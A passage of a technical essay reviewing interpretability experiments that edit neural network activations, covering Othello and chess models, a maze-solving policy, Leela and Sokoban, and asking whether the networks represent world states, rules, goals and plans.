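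A more practical experiment would use two boards that differ in one disc far from a promising move. The squares around the move should look the same on both boards, but the move should win on one and lose on the other, and only several turns later. If editing the distant disc changed the network's prediction in the right direction in many such cases, simple preferences would be an unlikely explanation. Evidence that the network also represents the later moves and depends on them, as Jenner and colleagues found in the chess engine Leela, would strengthen the case.

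The network seems unlikely to pass, because its board is inaccurate and it often makes illegal moves. Its small training set may be part of the reason, but results from other networks suggest that the kind of data matters too. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, researchers trained small transformers to move around grids. The one trained on random walks developed a robust internal map, whereas those trained to produce shortest paths learned a fundamentally different algorithm. The two taxi networks differed in a similar way. Purposeful routes cover fewer situations and tend to follow familiar patterns, so a network can probably predict many of them without tracking the whole map.

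## Does an edit reach the state the model uses, and does it last?

An edit is evidence for or against any of the three readings only if it changes the activations the network uses to compute its output. Editing along the directions a probe finds doesn't guarantee this. The board can be read from those directions, but the network may compute its moves from other directions, or from the same ones in an earlier layer.

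Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with one to eight layers and edited one layer at a time. In the eight-layer model, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" correctly classified 90.8% of squares after the first layer and 99.5% after each of the last three. To test an edit, they took a position with two possible moves, ran the model on the second move, and changed its activations to represent the board after the first. They then checked whether the model's predictions resembled those that normally follow the first move. The predictions did when the edit was in a middle layer early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes are most accurate there. Editing also failed in a one-layer model, which still predicts legal moves about 95% of the time.

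Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow models represent the board without using it, which may be too strong. The probe for the one-layer model reads the residual stream after the only layer, when only the final output step remains. That step takes weighted sums, which can't determine whether a line has an opponent's disc in the middle and the player's own disc at the end. An edit there would probably fail even if the layer had used the board. The board also stays readable late in a deep model because layers only add to the stream, but by then the model has computed most of its moves.

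### Four versions of Othello

Brodjian and colleagues asked which features of a game make its board editable. They trained the same eight-layer transformer on four versions of Othello, so that any differences would come from the rules. In the standard game, a move flips 2.2 discs on average. The second version lets players place a disc next to any of their own, including diagonally. Trapped discs still flip, but only 0.27 per move. The third version has the same placement rule as the second but no flips. The fourth is the checkerboard game described earlier, which has the standard placement rule and no flips.

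The researchers compared three editors. Let z be the activations at the last position in one layer and s* the target board. The first editor uses a linear probe f(z) = Wz + b:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z)).

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. It turns a desired change in the probe's reading into the smallest change in activations that produces it, and with α = 1 the new reading matches the target exactly. The second editor is the gradient edit from the original Othello experiment, here with 100 steps. The third editor doesn't use a probe. It uses a small network g, trained to predict activations from boards, and replaces the whole vector in one layer:

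z* = g(s*).

This is called an inverse map. None of the editors learns from the outputs an edit should produce, so they can't simply learn to give the right answer.

The table shows the Edit Index over 1,000 edits, each changing the colour of one disc after 20 moves, with Edit Fidelity in brackets. The researchers count an editor as successful if its Edit Index is at least +0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25. The second column gives the accuracy of a linear probe, where 0 is no better than guessing each square's most common content and 1 is perfect.

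| Rules | Probe | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |

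All three editors work on the standard game, and each simplification makes the board harder to edit. Probe accuracy does not predict this, since probes read the board most accurately in the two games without flips. In those games, a probe can recover the board from the list of moves alone as well as it can from the network, so the network has less need to build one.

The third game is puzzling because its legal moves still depend on the colours of the discs. One possible explanation is that the edited boards are impossible. Without flips, the number of moves determines how many discs of each colour are on the board, so no game can lead to a board with one disc recoloured. The researchers therefore recoloured one disc of each colour at the same time, which can give a possible board. The inverse map then reached +0.88, but both probe-based editors still failed. An inverse map trained only on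 move 20 reached +0.86 even on the impossible boards. It also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player moves.

So the third network holds something that an edit can change, in a form that seems to depend on whose turn it is. The table shows only how well general-purpose editors work, not whether a network has any editable board. The researchers also point out that a harder environment may be less editable for reasons unrelated to how the network represents its state.

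The results by layer help explain why the standard game is so editable. The inverse map succeeded there only after the fourth and fifth layers, and anywhere else it left the prediction worse than no edit. A separate test blocked the last layers from reading earlier positions. Blocking from the seventh layer onward barely affected the network's predictions, but blocking from the fifth layer or earlier clearly damaged them. This suggests that the network has collected most of what it needs from the move list by about the fifth layer.

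I find this better evidence for an internal board than the high score. The inverse map replaces everything at the last position with a vector computed from the board alone. The remaining layers hardly depend on the move list after that, yet they still produce mostly the right moves. They may well use local pattern detectors, but if so, the detectors get their information from the board.

### Two moving discs

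The second environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. An observer looks at two discs that move in straight lines at constant speed. Each frame is a row of 128 pixels, one for each ray the observer sends out, and a pixel is bright if its ray hits a disc. The network learns to predict the next frame. The simulator's state is eight numbers, the positions and velocities of both discs, and an edit moves one disc to a different position.

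Probes decode these numbers well, but probe-based edits failed. The pseudoinverse editor reached an index of −0.10 and the gradient editor −0.16, both with a fidelity of 0.04. The pseudoinverse editor can make the linear probe output exactly the new position, but the predicted frame still doesn't move. The inverse map did better, with an index of +0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66.

Brodjian and colleagues doubt that the inverse map found the network's true world state where the probes had missed it. When they applied the network's output step to each layer in turn, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third layer and most of it after the fifth. The inverse map also starts to work after the third layer and improves little after the fifth. They suspect that the early layers shift the recent frames along, the later layers refine the resulting picture, and the inverse map writes part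 of that picture. A network that works this way would not need to represent where the discs are in two-dimensional space.

Two other results fit this account, in which an edit works better the closer the edited description is to a picture. Replacing the last three frames of the input with frames from the edited world worked about as well as the inverse map (+0.63). Probe-based edits improved when the probes learned categories that group positions that look the same to the observer, reaching +0.51 and +0.60 with only five rays.

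This doubt applies less to Othello. If the inverse map worked by writing the finished moves, it should work best in the last layers, but it fails there.

### What a network has to remember

Brodjian and colleagues explain the difference between the two environments with an idea from computational mechanics, a field that studies how much of a process's past one needs to predict its future. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if they predict the same future, whatever inputs u arrive from outside in the meantime:

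x ~ x′ if P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for all u.

Two Othello games that reach the same board with the same player to move have the same possible continuations, so a network can treat them alike without predicting any worse. The causal state is the smallest summary of the history that allows the best possible prediction. The simulator's state always contains enough information for that prediction, but the causal state may leave some of it out. In the checkerboard game, it leaves out each disc's colour, because the disc's square already determines it.

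The researchers suggest that in standard Othello, a network can't predict as well from a summary much simpler than the board, while in Rayworld it probably can. They offered this explanation after the fact, but it led to the prediction that if a network has to be ready for more possible inputs, its causal state should move closer to the simulator's state and edits should work better.

They tested this by showing each frame from a different viewpoint and giving the network the next viewpoint only after its internal state was fixed, so the state had to contain enough information to draw the discs from any side. In an eight-ray version of Rayworld, this raised the pseudoinverse editor's index from +0.21 to +0.55 and the gradient editor's from −0.07 to +0.42. With 128 rays the gains were smaller, and neither editor succeeded. The gain disappeared when the network could access the whole history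 after receiving the viewpoint. Showing the same five viewpoints in every frame didn't help either, because the network then always had the next viewpoints in advance.

The theory covers what a network must be able to tell apart, but not where or in what form the network stores that information. For example, the future of the third Othello game depends on the colours of the discs, so the causal state has to include them, yet probe-based edits fail even on possible boards. A transformer can look up who placed each disc whenever it needs to, so it may never collect the colours in one place.

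### When a failed edit misleads

An edit to a fact can fail even when the network uses that fact. One suspected cause is self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for damage to earlier ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated (disabled) one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. Each head adds something directly to the score of the correct next word. If later components did nothing, removing the head would lower the score by exactly that amount, so

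self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution.

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes removing a head raised the score. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing one part makes the stream smaller, so everything else counts for more.

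Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing is being repaired. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict. At λ = 1 these neurons have their normal value, at 0 they favour neither answer, and at −1 they have the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r followed a straight line:

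E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, and negative for 52 of them. These 52 counteract the signal even in ordinary runs. When a researcher weakens the signal, they counteract it less, which looks like repair.

If this is right, self-repair matters less for world-state edits than for ablations. A counterweight would also respond to a real change in the situation, so a good edit should reproduce that response too. A counterweight can make a single component look unimportant, but it is no reason to expect an edit of natural strength to fail. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off once λ goes beyond −1, so researchers should test several strengths, including some within the normal range.

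The disc in Othello-GPT probably changed back for a different reason, namely that later layers can still read the old board from earlier positions. One remedy is to repeat the edit in each later layer, as Li and colleagues did. Another is to edit the earlier positions as well. In the third Othello game, the inverse map's index rose from −0.03 to +0.40 when the researchers also wrote the new board at the position where the disc was placed. A third remedy is to block later layers from reading earlier positions and see whether the edit holds.

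Repeating an edit at several layers makes it more likely to work, but makes success harder to interpret because the edit reaches every later component directly. An edit made once that still changes the output is better evidence. Nanda and colleagues usually needed to edit several layers, while the pseudoinverse editor worked with one. This comparison doesn't show how much repetition is necessary, because the two methods differ in several ways, and Brodjian and colleagues also tried multipliers of up to 100 and kept the best setting.

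Researchers also need to know whether a failure comes from the network or the editor. The best check is to run the network on a history that leads to the target state and patch in the resulting activations. In Rayworld this reached +0.91, far above any other edit, so the probe-based editors failed because they didn't supply the right vector. In standard Othello, legal play can reach 441 of the 1,000 edited boards, so the same check is possible for those.

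### When a successful edit misleads

The opposite error is an edit that changes the output for the wrong reason, for instance by altering other facts along with the intended one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured such side effects in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb should agree with "boy". The researchers edited whether BERT represents the subject as singular or plural, then used separate probes, trained on other data, to check two things. Completeness is how fully the subject's number changed, and selectivity is how well the number of the other noun, "keys", stayed the same. Reliability combines the two:

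reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient edits (three versions) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Removing the property (two methods) | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.46 |

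Gradient edits, the type first used on Othello-GPT, had large side effects here, although they were the most reliable type in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers. They changed BERT's answers most at strengths above the most reliable one, so a researcher who picks the strength that changes the output most will tend to pick an edit with more side effects. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to newer language models.

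Scoring all the legal moves in Othello catches some side effects of an edit, but the edit could also disturb the model's representation of a square that doesn't affect the current legal moves. Separate probes for the other 63 squares would catch this.

Edits can also create activations that never occur in normal runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every copied number comes from a normal run. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods. A shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can switch on a hidden pathway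 that happens to give the expected output. Researchers can compare edited activations with normal ones, or train the edit to keep activations close to normal. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, Grant and colleagues used such training to reduce the shift without making the edit less accurate.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a simple example of a hidden pathway. A tiny network turns its input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output therefore always equals the input, and the second activation is always 0. Now run it on 1 and patch in the sum of the first two activations from a run on 5, splitting the change equally between them:

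(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1), with output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is what we would expect if the input were 5, but the third activation, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch worked through the second activation, which normal runs never use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report finding it in a real language model too. They think patches in the residual stream are less prone to it than patches inside a layer.

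Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". The test for an illusion removes the part of a patch that doesn't affect the next step and checks whether the rest still works. They applied it to a patch of the third activation alone, which is plainly the right patch in this network. The output fell from 5 to 1.8, so a good patch would fail the test. They also say that the patches inside the real model's layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

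I think Wu and colleagues are right about the test, but the example is still valid. A patch can produce exactly the right output through a route the network doesn't normally use. This shows that the network can produce the output that way, and is misleading only if someone takes it to describe how the network normally works.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a simpler check that compares the effect of patching part of the activations with the effect of patching all of them at the same place. The part often has the larger effect. In one small language model that judged film reviews, patching a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to roughly the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Methods that train a direction to have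 a large effect will pick out such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

Their check wouldn't catch the patch in the tiny network, because copying all three activations also gives 5. To catch it, one has to notice that the second activation never varies in normal runs.

These problems are less likely to affect the Othello edits than many patches in language models. Researchers trained the probes to read the board rather than to change the model's moves, and discs change owner in every game, so the directions for "mine" and "yours" are hardly dormant. But researchers often chose the strength of an edit by its effect on the output, so the warning from the BERT work applies here too.

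### How long an edit lasts

Nearly all of these experiments score only the next output, but a simulator would carry the changed state forward, and so would a system that uses the state to predict where its actions lead. In Rayworld, on 32 test cases, the inverse map reached an index of +0.61 for the next frame but −0.63 one step later, so the prediction had largely returned to the old world.

This happens because a transformer reprocesses its input sequence at every step. After the edit, the sequence contains one predicted frame with the disc in its new place and many earlier frames with the disc on its old path, and the network's predictions follow the earlier frames.

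Brodjian and colleagues made the edit last by rewriting those frames. They kept the moved disc's velocity and calculated backward where it would have been at each earlier step. Starting from the first frame, which they left unchanged, they wrote each calculated state into the network with the inverse map and used the network's prediction as the next frame of the new history. The edited disc then stayed on its new path in the network's predictions over 15 steps. The simulator supplied only the states, and the network generated all the new frames. The researchers note that these frames drift from the correct ones, so errors may build up over longer periods.

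The square experiment by Shih and colleagues gives similar evidence. Their edits usually lasted for at least three more steps, but in that task the model writes down each new position, so the text soon matches the edit.

Rewriting the history would help little in Othello. In the worked example, the move list still has White playing at C3, and no legal game leads to the board with a black disc there, so no move list would produce that board. If a legal game could reach the edited board, a researcher could give the network that game's moves and skip the edit. She could also repeat the edit after every move, updating the board each time, but then she would be working out how the changed game develops, and the network would only have to predict one move after each edit.

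## Do edits to rules, skill or goals change outputs as well?

Edits to boards and beakers correspond only to the change of location in the three-edit example with the doors and corridors. To reveal a planner, an edit has to change what an action leads to or what an outcome is worth. Researchers have edited the rules of a game, whose turn it is, the players' skill, the place a network is heading for and its planned moves. Most of these edits change the output, but several change only another fact about the current situation.

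### Which game is being played

*MetaOthello* comes closest to a rule edit in Othello. The researchers trained one network on two versions of the game at once, using 20 million random games of each. One was standard Othello ("Classic"). The other, NoMidFlip, has the same starting position and rule for where a player may move, but only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour.

An invented position shows how the games differ. A1 holds a black disc, B1, C1 and D1 hold white discs, and Black plays at E1.

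| | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | black | white | white | white | empty | empty |
| After it, in Classic | black | black | black | black | black | this row gives White no move here |
| After it, in NoMidFlip | black | black | white | black | black | legal for White |

The same list of moves leads to two different boards, and so to different legal moves. Many lists are possible in both games, and the best prediction is then a mixture. If p is the probability that the game is Classic, given the moves so far, and n_C and n_N are the numbers of legal moves in the two games, the probability of a move x should be

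P(x) = p · [x legal in Classic] / n_C + (1 − p) · [x legal in NoMidFlip] / n_N,

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An edit to the represented game should change p and leave both boards alone.

The network estimates which game it is continuing, Classic or NoMidFlip, and the researchers traced this estimate to a short path through the network. Neurons in the fourth layer produce most of the signal, which is mainly about squares that the two games would fill differently. One attention head in the fifth layer then passes the signal to that layer's neurons. For each part of this path, the researchers learned a direction that separates the two games. They then used these directions to steer the network on new move lists that are legal in both games.

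They scored the edit on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Without an edit, 48% of the probability on these moves went to the Classic ones. Steering toward Classic raised this to 68%, and steering toward NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. As a control, they steered the next most influential head in the fifth layer along its own learned direction, which did not change the share. The effect is therefore specific to this path, but it is weaker toward Classic, where steering still left about a third of the probability on NoMidFlip moves.

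This edit belongs in the location row of the example, because a table with one list of legal moves for each board would pass the test. The edit resembles swapping the ends of the corridors, since the two games differ in what a move does, but the network's prediction depends on what earlier moves have done to the board and doesn't require working out what the next move will do. In a related test, steering in the fifth layer made NoMidFlip moves more likely but hardly changed how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board. The network apparently represents both boards, and the edit changes which one the prediction depends on.

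In a third game, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be possible in Classic after ten moves. When a move list fit both games, the network treated the game as Classic and represented the DelFlank board poorly. Steering in the second or third layer made the network favour DelFlank moves and raised the accuracy of a probe for the DelFlank board from 67.1% to 77.4%.

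Here the edit seems to change how the network turns moves into a board, which is closer to editing a transition than any other Othello edit. However, the network applies the changed rule only to moves already made. A stronger test would use a network trained on games under both sets of rules, with players who try to win. The researcher would choose a position with the same board in both games, then switch which game the network represents, so that a candidate move would flip different discs. The position would have to be unlike those in training, because otherwise the network could pass the test by using a stored list of good moves for each game.

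An edit can also change the output without changing the rules or the board. In another pairing, both games are standard Othello, but one uses a scrambled vocabulary in which each token stands for a different square. Applying a single rotation to the activations at any layer except the last made the network continue a Classic game almost perfectly in the scrambled vocabulary.

Researchers also need to check how strong such edits are. Shih and colleagues steered two ordinary language models toward a task, roughly a rule for turning an input word into an output word. The vector that made one model put verbs into the past tense was 77 times as large as the change that a correct prompt normally causes at that layer. For translation into Spanish in the other model, the vector was 26 times as large. Vectors of natural size had almost no effect. An edit can thus make a model follow a different rule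 only because it is too large to occur in normal use, and such a result is only weak evidence of how the model normally represents the rule.

### Signals that a move breaks the rules

Linear probes could also detect from Othello-GPT's activations whether a move was legal. Cao and colleagues divided illegal moves into those onto an occupied square, those that capture no discs, and those that would have been legal for the other player, and the probes could distinguish these three kinds as well.

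They also found a signal that needs no labelled examples. If z_t is the vector of activations at move t, the length of the step from the previous move is

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖.

These steps tend to get shorter after an illegal move, compared with legal games. A score based on the four steps before the move and the four from the move onward ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The score does better for moves that trap nothing (76%) than for moves onto an occupied square (60%).

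Cao and colleagues made no edits and leave the causal question to future work, so their results don't fill any row of the example. Even a successful edit to this signal might not count as editing a rule. If pushing the activations toward "illegal" stopped the network from predicting F1, that would change whether it treats one move as legal. Changing a rule should change which moves it treats as legal on many boards, depending on where the discs are.

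### Whose turn it is and which corner a player likes

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a University of Chicago research project, Baldwin trained an Othello network on five million random games and edited its representation of whose turn it was. A linear probe could read the player to move from the network with more than 99% accuracy. Counting moves doesn't always show whose turn it is, because players sometimes have to pass.

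Changing the turn is a good test of the relation c = m × t, where c is a disc's colour, m is its owner relative to the player to move, and t is the turn. If t changes and the colours stay the same, every "mine" disc must become "yours" and vice versa. Baldwin changed only t, by adding the direction for "black to play" after the first layer. The represented board stayed the same at first, then the network rebuilt it for the new player over the next layers, with some mistakes. In his main example, the network then gave high probability to nearly the right set of moves, plus two illegal ones, and he traces this error to the mistakes in the rebuilt board. The edit worked poorly in the first few moves of a game and more consistently later.

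Changing which player moves next is another location edit, because that is part of the current state. It is more informative than changing a single disc, because the network has to recompute many facts from that one change. But the network still doesn't need to predict the result of any move.

In a second experiment, Baldwin generated games in which each player had something more like a goal, a favoured corner of the board. Players made the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A probe on a network trained on these games identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. But a probe on a network trained without such games reached 93%, because discs cluster near the favoured corner.

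Editing the favoured corner worked only partly. With some tuning, the move nearest the new corner became the top prediction, but the old favourite still ranked above the other legal moves. A stronger edit made legal and illegal moves about equally likely. The edit also disrupted the model's representation of the board, which later layers then repaired. The probe's direction therefore probably encodes disc positions as well as the preference.

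Even if the experiment had fully succeeded, it wouldn't have filled the value row either. The simulated players choose squares from a fixed ranking without computing what happens after a move, so a network can predict them perfectly without representing any outcome. The experiment is a useful warning that a represented preference can describe only stored habits.

### The board and the players' skill in chess

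Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained language models on records of 16 million human chess games. The larger model has 50 million parameters and makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identify the contents of 99.6% of squares.

To edit the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on its square. The network should then continue as if the piece were gone. He also edited skill. Elo ratings estimate a chess player's strength from past results. A probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 70% for networks with random weights. The skill vector is the average activation in 2,000 games between strong players minus the average in 2,000 games between weak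 ones. The table gives the results for the larger network, which played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level.

| Measure | No edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Piece removed: moves legal on the edited board | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| Piece removed: moves legal on the original board | 99.9% | 85.4% |
| Skill raised: win rate from the normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Skill lowered: win rate from the normal starting position | 69.6% | 11.9% |
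| Skill raised: win rate after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The board edit clearly succeeded, although it also made the positions of other pieces less distinct. This matters for the dispute about Othello because researchers had little success with board edits in a network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen suspected that this network had too little training data, and his own was trained on about 120 times as many games. A network trained on purposeful play can apparently still form an editable board if it is trained on enough games.

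The effect on skill is largest in games that open with random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as being between weak players, so the network was probably predicting weak play, and the edit made it predict stronger play. A win rate of 43.2% also shows that the network could play much better from these positions than it normally did.

In the three-edit example, raising skill would be like replacing a player who often takes the wrong door with one who rarely does. The doors still lead to the same places and both players want the apple, so the skill edit fills neither the transition row nor the value row. A network could pass by combining two sets of habits, one typical of strong players and one of weak players, with the edit changing the mix. These habits would have to be fairly general, since few human games contain positions like those after 20 random moves. An edit that made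 the network predict a player who is trying to lose would be more informative, especially if nobody in the training data had played that way.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

Networks trained by reward are a more promising place to look for goals, because training favours actions that lead to the reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that was trained to move a mouse through mazes and rewarded when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes moves the mouse to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

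Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network whose activations mark the position of the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. They replaced these channels with the ones from a run on another maze and checked the most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this action changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%, so the channels carry mainly the cheese's position.

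They could also redirect the mouse by raising a single activation out of 32,768. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to each square, so that long routes wouldn't score lower just for being long. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must represent the cheese's position elsewhere too. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

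Moving the cheese changes what each route leads to, much like swapping the ends of the corridors. But the cheese's position is also part of the network's input at every step, and it varied during training. A network that stored a rule for each combination of maze and cheese position would respond to the edit without predicting anything, so the location row is again enough to explain the result. Because the network has to get around walls, a simple tendency to move toward the cheese probably doesn't explain everything it does.

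Even when the number of steps to the cheese is the same, the network is more likely to go for cheese that is close in a straight line. This is evidence against pure planning, because straight-line distance doesn't affect how soon the mouse can eat. It looks more like a reaction to seeing cheese nearby. Editing the represented walls would test planning better. If the network plans and is edited to represent a gap as closed, it should take the detour from the first step, including in mazes where the detour starts in the opposite direction.

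Mini and colleagues also tried to change the network's attraction to cheese. They computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus those without it, and subtracted it during later runs. The mouse then went for the cheese much less often, but adding the vector instead had no effect on how often it did. In most of the mazes examined in an appendix to the paper, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A general dislike of cheese would not depend on where the cheese is, and it should make the mouse avoid cheese, not just ignore it.

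### Future moves in a chess engine

The chess engine Leela is close to a positive control. The full engine makes model-based choices by design, because its search program tries out moves, uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions, and mostly plays the moves that lead to good ones. It is unclear whether the network does anything similar by itself when it proposes a move in a single pass, without search.

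Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though neither the knight nor the pawn moves to that square.

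The researchers made a small change to the board that ruins the solution but hardly affects the weaker network. They then patched activations from the run on the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. About two thirds of the way through the network, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the unrelated squares lowered the log odds by 0.55.

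Two further edits blocked specific information from moving between squares. One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test. In effect, the network could still represent the rook on h4 but not what the rook would attack from there.

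Of all these experiments, this comes closest to filling the transition row, because the edits remove information about where a move leads and the network's support for the present move drops. But the edits only damage the right answer, and nobody predicted which move Leela should switch to. In the example, the planner switches to the other door when the corridor ends trade places. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. It might follow one promising line and play that line's first move if the line works out. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) presents evidence that the network considers more than one line, up to seven moves ahead, but this doesn't show that it chooses between them by their results.

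### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. They computed which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate.

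The researchers repeated the earlier patching and attention experiments on forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The network seems to look ahead as usual, but it doesn't play the move that the look-ahead favors. Most of the right moves were checks or captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead.

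Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure such a preference, they took a feature c of a position, such as the threats a player faces, and computed its expected change over the network's possible moves:

Δc = Σ P(move) × [c(position after the move) − c(position now)].

They then worked out which change in activations would most affect Δc, averaged this over ordinary positions, and steered the network in the resulting direction. An edit just before the final layer that put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this edit solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions did clearly worse.

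Of the chess edits, this one comes closest to the value row, because it changes how much weight the network gives to a property of the resulting position. A simpler explanation is that the edit makes forceful moves more likely everywhere. Puzzles reward such moves, so a general push toward checks and sacrifices would also recover many of them. Testing the network on positions where a tempting sacrifice fails would distinguish the two explanations. If the edited network played the sacrifice only where it works, it must still be using look-ahead to choose its moves.

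Leela also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. To get these ratings, the researchers had to give the network each resulting position as input. The network can therefore identify the better outcome when given both positions, but it may not have compared them when it chose the move. The search program makes that comparison explicitly, and with enough search the full engine finds the moves that the network alone discards.

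### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of what its actions do. The network processes each position three times before it acts, and does better if it gets more time.

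Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained small linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw picture of the level. When drawn as arrows on the board, the activation probes' predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets.

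These paths change while the network computes. In one level, it first extends a short, blocked route to a target, then replaces it with a longer one. Paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, much as in some standard search algorithms. The researchers could also make the network form and carry out a different plan by editing the represented one.

A plan edit comes too late to fill any row of the apple example. It would be like writing "go right" into the system after it has compared the doors. The system would then go right whether its original "left" came from a planner or from a cached value. The edit shows that the network acts on its plan, but the evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from watching routes form and change. That evidence is fairly strong, because a network following a stored route wouldn't need to explore a blocked path first. To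 fill the transition row, a researcher could edit the network's representation of a wall and leave the plan alone. If the network evaluates its plans, it should then abandon the blocked route and find another by itself.

### Editing what an action or an outcome is worth

In language models, the closest experiment to a value edit comes from Luo and colleagues, who had found that models represent which move is best and often choose another. Pushing activations along the probe's direction did little, so they learned a direction from natural changes instead. In the grid task, they compared prompts that were alike except that one square was blocked in one and free in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in the distances to the goal, Δv, and the change in activations, Δh. They then fitted a matrix B so that

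Δh ≈ B Δv,

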